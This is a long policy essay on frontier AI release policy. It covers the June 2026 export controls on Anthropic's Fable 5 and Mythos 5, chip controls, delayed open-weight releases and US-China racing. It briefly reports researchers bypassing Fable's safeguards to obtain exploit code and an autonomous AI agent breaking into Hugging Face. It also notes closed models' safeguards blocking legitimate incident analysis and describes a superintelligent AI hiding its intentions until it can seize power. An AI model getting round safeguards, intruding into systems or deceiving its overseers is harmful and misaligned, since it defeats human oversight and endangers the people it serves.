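Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, used either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

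Lutnick did this with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

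Neither ground fits the letter well. The regulation is about particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also broke with the department's traditional view that using a hosted program is not an export, which Mayer Brown traces to published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the government is likely to reply that a rival could use distillation, which means sending a hosted model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

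*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 law. In July the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the order.

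The government gave more than one reason for the controls. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

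Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and objected to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order didn't keep the exploit from foreign intelligence agencies, because they could get it from a Chinese company's model.

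On 26 June the department let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models before release.

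Allies had lost access to the models along with everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had stunted their cyber capabilities. Some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. In China, Z.ai used the shutdown to advertise its downloadable GLM-5.2.

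The episode is good evidence for the closed-frontier camp's claim that a closed model can be withdrawn after release. A government and a company withdrew a frontier model worldwide three days after its release, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. But an order about Chinese and Russian intelligence also cut off American businesses and allied countries, so the episode is poor evidence that governments can direct this power precisely at a rival.

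### What remains possible once weights are public

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026, Lawfare) argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest chokepoint, because a rival needs a lot of hardware to make full use of a very large model. Chip controls matter much less for a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, and a terrorist who needs one copy for a few weeks may not need many chips.

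Limiting who can query a hosted model may slow distillation, so access to the next model is another possible chokepoint. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a chokepoint outside AI, and it works regardless of which model a customer has used.

Governments might instead try to prevent publication. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to release the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. Their precedent is the treaty that bans biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed that treaty and ran a vast secret weapons programme anyway. A ban on publication would be easier to check in one respect, since nobody can publish a model in secret, but the weights would already be public by the time other countries noticed a violation.

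The chance of success depends heavily on how many developers could break the ban. Suppose ten could train such a model, and each had an independent 10 percent chance per year of publishing it or losing it to a leaker. The chance that nobody did so in a year would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

With three developers, it would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. Chip controls could therefore help make a ban workable by limiting how many developers can train the model.

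The United States has no ready legal means of banning the publication of model weights. Its November rule deleted the export category for weights. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category that the Commerce Department could use for newly controlled technology, but export law largely leaves published material alone, so a ban would probably need a new statute and would face a free-speech challenge. An American ban would also not affect the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. A general ban by both countries looks unrealistic while Beijing gains so much from publishing. A narrower ban on models that could help amateurs make biological weapons seems achievable, since both governments have reason to fear such models and China is already considering limits on its most advanced models.

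### Chinese self-sufficiency

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is the best-known critic of chip controls. Critics like him see self-improving AI as another step in normal progress. They argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chips faster, and that selling to China keeps it dependent on American hardware. The Chinese analysts Tao cites partly agree. They expect tighter controls to limit China's access to advanced computing, but think demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips.

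The table gives Rhodium Group's estimates of the American stock of computing power in 2030 under different policies, as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use. In the first scenario, which takes a transactional approach, Washington would let Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it would close off remote access and smuggling and roll back the H200 licences.

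| US policy | China's chip production expands poorly | China's chip production expands well |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves a larger gap in both columns, but that comparison assumes that American policy doesn't affect China's chip industry, which the critics dispute. If strict enforcement turned a poor expansion into a good one, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030, the same as under the transactional approach with a poor expansion. Its lead would also have been larger in 2027, when Rhodium puts the gap at 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under the transactional approach. On these figures, the controls wouldn't backfire by 2030 even if they helped Chinese chipmakers that much.

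Export controls could still backfire later. If China builds a strong chip industry, American chip controls would no longer constrain it in the 2030s, and Washington would have used up the threat of cutting off chips, which it might have kept in reserve. Defenders reply that Beijing is already trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, so the dependence that critics hope to preserve may not last even without controls. Controls on chip-making tools also make China less likely to succeed in expanding its chip industry.

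The disagreement is largely about timing. If AI can build its own successors within a year or two, the gap in 2027 matters most and self-sufficiency in 2035 hardly matters. If AI speeds up its own research only gradually, a brief advantage isn't worth giving up permanent leverage. Rhodium treats timing as the fundamental question in the debate.

Estimates of the present computing gap vary widely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, implied a ratio of twenty to one in May, whereas Rhodium's starting figure for 2027 is about six to one. The estimates may differ partly because Rhodium counts all the computing available to Chinese firms, while Liang spoke of China's own capacity.

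### Controls as a sign of a bid for dominance

Chinese leaders might also see the controls as an attempt to dominate them. The Bureau of Industry and Security states openly that the November rule will undermine the ability of companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The agency released the rule days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. On the day the June controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. A Chinese official who took that comparison seriously could conclude that the United States wanted such a weapon for itself.

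Hendrycks and colleagues share some of this concern. They oppose a government-run "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) because they expect China to act against it before it succeeds. They object to a bid for monopoly but support chip controls that keep hardware from terrorists. However, the Chinese government may see a policy that denies chips to every Chinese company as closer to a bid for monopoly than to counter-terrorism.

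American officials can reply that the controls have a military purpose, since the Bureau's list of dangers includes better weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyber-espionage. That is a legitimate reason to deny a rival technology, but it is unlikely to reassure the rival. It would be more promising to make the controls mutual, with each country tracking its own chips and keeping them from third parties. Mutual tracking would suit the aim of stopping terrorists, but it would not help preserve an American lead.

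The hawks could also try to show that the lead is meant for safety by visibly slowing down while they are ahead. China would need some way to verify this, and might reasonably ask why it should stay behind in the meantime. No country has yet tried slowing its frontier AI development in exchange for a rival's acceptance of export controls.

Rhodium expects Washington to settle between strict enforcement and the transactional approach, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and influence in the White House keeps shifting between advisers. That could be the worst course for the closed-frontier scenario. Beijing would still see an effort to hold it back and would keep building its own chip industry, while smuggling and rented computing would shrink the US lead that was supposed to allow time for caution.

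## The case for releasing older models and keeping the frontier closed

A developer can keep its newest model closed and still release the weights of last year's model. By the time a model is a year old, many paying customers have moved on to its successor and the developer has seen how people try to misuse it, so the developer loses little by publishing the weights. Supporters of a hybrid regime hope such releases will provide much of the value of open weights while preserving the lead that could allow time for safety work.

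If the plan works, foreign governments and companies get useful models that the US government cannot switch off, and outside researchers can study the internals of models that were recently among the best. For several months, only the developer's staff and monitored customers can use the newest model, so the developer can look for dangers before anyone else has a copy. Published work supports the argument that this delay helps developers find dangers. Any benefit for the race between the United States and China, or any effect on nuclear risk, is mostly inference.

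A model doesn't have to be the best to be useful. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models, had to work out how an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the response team first sent records of the attack to closed frontier models, whose safeguards treated the material as offensive and blocked the analysis. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. This is only one case, but in a real emergency a model the team controlled was more useful than stronger ones on other companies' servers.

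### Six months to warn and prepare

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that the lag between closed and open models gives the world time to prepare. This is a reason to tolerate open models as long as they trail closed ones, but not an argument for publishing any, since Alexander is neutral on open weights and suspects they won't last.

Alexander estimates that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. Suppose developers learn to make their closed models safe, while open models of the same ability would be dangerous. The closed models would reach each dangerous ability first, which would leave about six months to warn people and prepare. After that, defenders would still have stronger AI than attackers. Someone who downloads a model also can't easily build a better one from it, because that takes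 far more computing power than running the downloaded model.

The argument depends on closed models being safe, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align AI. It also depends on people having enough notice to prepare, and six months is too short to protect the slow-to-patch systems that worry Hendrycks and colleagues. The notice may be even shorter, since in Raschka's comparison the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in late 2026.

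Alexander worries more about criminals and terrorists than about a takeover by an open model. He would still wait for a "first foreshock" before asking for a ban, because people resent preparing for a disaster but demand action after a small one. Criminals with AI might do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would step in long before the internet became unusable. Biological attacks by non-state groups mostly fail, and the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of them is zero. Alexander argues that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to frighten governments into a ban.

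Alexander concedes that this warning might never come. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. If attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and models take one year to get from the first level to the second, the chance of no attempt in that year is

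e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61.

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. The second point seems stronger, because hacking is already common. But a ban after the first disaster could stop only later releases. Copies of the model that caused the disaster would still circulate, along with any stronger models that developers had published in the meantime.

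### Former flagships and models built for release

Developers that mix open and closed models can decide what to hold back before any disaster. Some publish their flagship model once a newer one has replaced it, while others build a separate, weaker model to publish.

Elon Musk's company xAI has published the weights of former flagship models. It released those of Grok 1 in March 2024, roughly four months after the model first appeared, according to Futurism. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Grok 3 had come out in February 2025, so its weights would be released about a year after the model. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that Musk repeated the pledge in February 2026, when the six months were up. But the weights had still not appeared on Hugging Face by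 mid-July, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*.

OpenAI instead built new models to release openly. It had planned to publish them earlier in the summer of 2025 but postponed the release for more safety tests. On 5 August it published gpt-oss in two sizes, under a licence that allows almost any use. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one performs close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which it kept closed. Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, said that customers wanted to retrain models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

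Meta used to publish its best models. It released the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, and Llama 4 was its most advanced model when released in 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described new Meta models, including Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. One small model is little evidence that Meta will publish its strongest, even though Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, promised "superintelligence for everyone" the same week. Google has published its small Gemma models since 2024 while keeping its Gemini models on its own servers.

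Former flagships have the advantage of a long record of use, but they are often awkward to run. xAI's instructions for running Grok 2.5 use eight processors, whereas the larger of the two gpt-oss models fits on one. At one point, xAI's page for the weights showed fewer than 8,000 downloads in a month and only seven retrained versions. The response to gpt-oss was much larger, but *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that it has included hundreds of copies with the safety training removed.

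Building a separate model gives the developer more control over what it publishes. The developer can choose the model's size, leave virology out of the training data, and test the model as an attacker would. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before deciding it was safe enough to publish. But outsiders who study gpt-oss learn less about GPT-5 than they would from GPT-5's own weights, even if those were released a year late. Publishing former flagships is therefore better if the main purpose of openness is to let people inspect the models that matter.

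A developer can also attach conditions to a release. xAI's licence bars using Grok 2.5 to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. But such terms are unlikely to stop a rival state. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

### How the release lag compares with rivals' lag

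The delay between announcing a model and publishing it has varied widely. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing the model in 2019, according to Commey, while Moonshot AI took 11 days to publish Kimi K3 in July 2026. The effect of a delay depends on which other models people can download by the time it ends.

Suppose a leading developer deploys a model on 1 January, and rivals' open models trail the frontier by six months. On 1 July, anyone can download something equally good from a rival. If the leader publishes its weights after twelve months, the world has already had an equivalent for half a year. If it publishes after three months, on 1 April, the world gets that level of ability three months sooner than it otherwise would. In general, if rivals' open models trail by *g* months and the leader's release lag is *L* months, the release brings the open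 frontier forward by

max(0, *g* − *L*) months.

The table applies this to several lags.

| Leader's release lag | Gain if rivals' open models trail by 6 months | Gain if they trail by 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Musk's plan for Grok 3) | 0 | 0 |
| 264 days (GPT-2) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 |
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | about 5.6 months | about 2.6 months |

The formula assumes that progress is steady and that models with equal overall ability are equally good for every purpose. In practice, an older American model might still be better than its Chinese rivals at a particular task, or easier to run.

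If the leader waited twelve months to release a model, it would gain little influence, because governments could already download a better Chinese one. Some governments might still prefer the American model because they trusted its developer more. Criminals would also gain little, because they too could already download the better Chinese model. Rival laboratories would learn something about how the leader built its models, but they would already have better ones. The race would look much as it does under a closed frontier.

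A three-month lag would make more difference. The leader's model would be the best that anyone could download, so more countries would probably build on it. Many people already present these releases this way. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, describes the release of Grok 2.5 as part of a contest over China's lead in open models, and heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* gives a similar reason for gpt-oss. But criminals would also get each new ability three months earlier, and Alexander's six months of warning would shrink to three. Chinese developers could train their next models on the outputs of a recent American one. A country would lose less by being second, but the leader would have less room to be cautious, and whether that calms the race depends on how competitors behave when the contest is close.

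The leader can shorten the warning time by publishing early, but it can't lengthen it by waiting, because its rivals decide when to publish comparable weights. In late 2026 those rivals are mostly Chinese companies, so Alexander's six months depend largely on decisions in China. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, *g* could become much larger, and a twelve-month-old American model might then be the best that anyone could download. Releasing older models, which had barely mattered before, would then bring the United States a lot of influence, but it might also give everyone access to dangerous new capabilities.

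### Deciding by safety instead of age

Fable 5 shows the problem with a fixed release schedule. Under a twelve-month rule, Anthropic would have to publish Fable 5's weights in June 2027. Anyone could then remove the safeguards and would probably have something close to the restricted Mythos 5.

Under the safety-based tiers proposed in *Beyond the Binary*, whose text dates from July 2025, government AI safety institutes would set danger thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. A developer could then make a "safety case", a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to evidence. Developers would still release most models to the public. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers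 access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

Under approved access, a single leak could make the weights public for good. But the developer could investigate the leak among a few hundred known people, which is impossible after an open release.

The right tier for a model can also change. *Beyond the Binary*, also by Petropoulos and colleagues, proposes asking whether a release is safe under current conditions, so a model that is too dangerous today might become safe to publish once suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly. Commey adds that equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one, or if defenders can protect against one faster than the other. Commey would have reviewers revisit a decision when new foreign weights appear,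 models become much cheaper to run, or people start removing safeguards.

A safety rule works poorly if only some developers follow it. Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Beyond the Binary* reports that DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 then scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest. Still, Anthropic's caution could not keep similar abilities off the internet if another company was willing to publish them.

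Supporters of a hybrid regime can answer that this makes the older American models safer to release. If criminals can already download an equivalent, one more copy makes little difference. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, concluding that it was no more dangerous than other existing models. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but as a general rule it sets no upper limit on risk. If each developer may match the most dangerous model already available, the permitted level of risk rises whenever the least careful developer publishes something worse. Petropoulos and colleagues call OpenAI's standard a moving target and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

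An absolute threshold would avoid that problem. A developer would refuse to publish a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, whatever its competitors had done. The developer might lose some influence abroad, and its refusal alone wouldn't remove the danger, but it would make an agreement with other developers possible, since nobody could join a ban on such models while publishing one. Greenblatt's estimate of about 100,000 expected deaths a year from open models with this ability suggests that even a partial agreement could save many lives.

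*Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that the safest course may then be to deny most of the world access to them. If so, a hybrid regime could gradually become a closed one. The models that developers could safely publish would stay about as capable as they were while frontier models improved, and a country relying on the published models would fall further behind each year.

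Developers might avoid this by removing dangerous knowledge from an older model before publishing it. Machine unlearning is meant to erase selected knowledge from a trained model, and other methods are meant to make safeguards hard to remove. These techniques are at an early stage, and critics say that they weaken useful abilities or that users can get round them. If one of them became reliable, the case for releasing former flagships would be much stronger, because a developer could release nearly all of a model's useful abilities while withholding its dangerous knowledge of virology.

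### Promises that a developer can drop

A release deadline has a large advantage over a safety test because anyone can see when a developer misses the deadline. It's FOSS could easily tell that Musk's deadline for Grok 3 had passed. If xAI had promised to publish the model only once it was safe, nobody outside the company would know whether the release was late.

A company can also use safety exceptions to protect its sales. Commey points out that keeping a model closed preserves subscription income and customers' dependence whether or not it gives defenders any useful time. Companies can also release models too readily, because an open model may win them users while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Developers are therefore poor judges of whether their own models should be released. The most workable rule is probably a minimum lag combined with tests by outsiders, who could block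 a release but would have to publish their reasons.

Even then, the developer might not keep its promise. Commey's comparison of release policies assumes that a laboratory can commit itself to an announced policy and date. The case of Grok 3 suggests that a public pledge from the head of the company isn't enough. A developer could deposit an encrypted copy of the weights with a trusted third party, which would publish the weights on the agreed date unless the outside testers objected. That would make the promise more credible, but it would also give spies another copy to steal.

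If American developers want other countries to rely on their older models, they will have to release them regularly enough that governments can plan for the next one. A country that planned around open weights for Grok 3, for example, did not get them.

### A frontier that rivals still cannot see

Even if everyone trusted a promise to release older models, the newest ones would stay hidden. *Beyond the Binary* anticipated that the United States might encourage open weights up to a certain level of ability while protecting its most advanced models as national security assets. Chinese military planners could study the older models to learn what American AI could do a year earlier, but they still wouldn't know its current abilities.

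If Beijing trusted the United States to release every model within twelve months, that might reassure it a little and make it less willing to take risks to stop one. But the two countries would still have very different amounts of computing power to run the model. And if AI sped up research as much as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a year's lead would matter a great deal, and a promise to share the model afterwards would do little to reassure Beijing.

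Alexander's case for waiting does not apply to the frontier either. He thinks governments can wait for a first disaster when the danger is hacking, because criminals with AI will give themselves away. But he thinks it would be foolish to wait for a warning from a superintelligent AI that meant to seize power, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. If the best closed models are months ahead of the open ones, that danger will probably appear first on a closed developer's own servers, in a model the developer has not finished studying. The developer would then need to use its lead for safety work, which neither a hybrid regime nor export controls require.

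## The case that racing is the danger under any release policy

A country can rush to build the next model under any of the three release policies. Some scholars therefore think the choice of policy matters less than whether states race at all. They write mainly about superintelligence and say little about open weights, so most of their view's implications for release policy have to be inferred.

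Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a racer as a state whose main aim in AI is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A racer avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. By this definition, American chip controls could be part of a race, depending on why the government imposes them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more open to such policies because they think a country can protect a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

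### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing exposes a country to three dangers. The simplest is that it could lose. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States, which would then have hastened the outcome it was racing to prevent.

The race could also start a war. It would encourage governments to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and leave each side less sure who was stronger, since nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear power over a technology they may dismiss as science fiction, but think leaders might do so if they could see a rival's AI rapidly building better AI.

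The third danger is that nobody stays in control of AGI. Developers can build it faster if they neglect safety, so a race encourages them to neglect it. A race also takes researchers away from safety work and makes the two countries less willing to do that work together. Unlike defeat, loss of control threatens the winner as much as the loser. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 percent saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043.

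Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a longer list. It also includes misuse by whoever controls the AI, a build-up of smaller disruptions until society breaks down, and a gradual handover of power to machines. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who refutes one has done little about the others. If there were five independent dangers, each with an invented 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be

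1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

Release policy could make some of these dangers larger and others smaller, but it wouldn't remove them.

### How the case for racing undermines itself

Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

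A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would see an American project to gain one as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman identify only three ways to avoid that danger. The rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely because of the buildings and electricity it would need. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

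China could erase the American lead by stealing the weights, but securing them against spies gives it more reason to use force. This problem is greatest for a closed frontier, where better protection for the weights leaves a rival with fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

If the first assumption is true, loss of control is also more likely. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so only a very rapid jump in ability would give one state a decisive advantage. Methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it. Even if they kept working, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over their own country as over its rivals, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

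The argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions, but there may be few of them in government. Katzke and Futerman say that American policy still mostly aims at a general lead over China. A government that expects AI to bring large but not decisive gains could rush to get them without giving its rivals a reason to start a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Having the best model may not be enough if a rival's is only slightly worse, and a rival can narrow a large gap by theft or sabotage. Prompt open releases would presumably make large gaps even rarer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes a similar argument about domestic policy. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules to move faster may soon lose its lead anyway.

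### Whether China is racing

If China isn't racing to superintelligence, American racing might provoke it to start. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on such a race, because they find little in its public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to get there before the United States. They agree that talk of a race comes mostly from America, and add that technology companies do much of the lobbying behind it. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But American policy is inconsistent, since a government determined to win would hardly have allowed sales of H200 chips to China.

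In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to other conditions that they think would be unlikely in a real race: governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models had open weights.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because public statements would reveal little about a secret programme. China may also be holding back only because it lacks computing power, a shortage that also helps explain its open weights. Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 suggest it is becoming more protective of its best models. China seems to be competing hard in AI without having publicly made superintelligence a national goal.

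### Restraint as a problem of trust

Two countries that both fear a race may still end up in one. The table shows how much a state would value each outcome, according to three accounts. Values can be compared only within a column. The racers' column is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the view they oppose.

| Outcome for a state | Racers' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
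|---|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racers' view, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it makes restraint look naive. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Suppose a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. On their numbers it should hold back as well if

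10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above one in nine. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence. The low threshold comes from the 10, however. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to think the other more likely than not to comply.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers support restraint less strongly than their conclusion does. In those numbers, a state that races does no worse if its rival holds back and better if its rival races, so any chance that the rival will race favours racing. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. If racing were certain to make the rival race too, holding back would be the better choice once it gave more than a one-in-three chance that the rival would also hold back. Odds that high are plausible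 if China isn't yet racing, but nobody has measured the effect of restraint on a rival's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Any such agreement would need inspections, and states often reject arms control because inspectors might learn too much. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, which has too many civilian uses. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to isolate, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

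That looks less certain now than it did in 2024. Frontier companies sell their models to the public, and the same training run could produce both a commercial product and a step towards superintelligence.

Rival countries can cooperate in some ways without inspections. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for keeping AI safe. Rendall and colleagues, like Hedlin, point to the nuclear safety technology that the United States shared with the Soviet Union. A developer could likewise share safety methods while keeping its weights private.

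### The case against slowing down first

Critics of restraint worry that the more careful country will stop and the less careful one will not. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. It would therefore go ahead, despite the risk to humanity. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent, and an unverified promise might not do that.

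Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also wanted a lead that would leave time for safety, and argued in 2024 that the United States could then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would let the United States finish, then accept American terms or lose a war that did bearable damage. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety. But these objections don't show that a country that stopped alone would be safer.

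Deterrence might restrain both sides without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, first by covert means or cyberattack and by bombing as a last resort, so none tries to build it. This has a large advantage over a pause because neither side has to trust the other's promises.

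Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might buy time but could also end in nuclear escalation. If AI made data centres very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. One side might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project. The threats would not stop chips and algorithms from gradually improving until the largest data centres were unnecessary, and they would have no effect on a model whose weights were already public.

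### Talks, promises and bills in 2026

The US and Chinese governments made some progress on talking to each other during 2026, but almost none on slowing down. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May to hold official talks on AI. At the White House in September, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

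Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the arrangement as including no commitment to slow AI development.

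Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The title of EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) sums up their differences. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If both armed forces followed it, this agreement would affect nuclear risk more directly than anything else the leaders announced, but it is only a statement of principle. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open. None of the reported terms limits the training of new models or the publication of weights.

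At home, the White House relied on voluntary promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps might make a race less reckless, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI or set rules on open weights, and all six companies are American.

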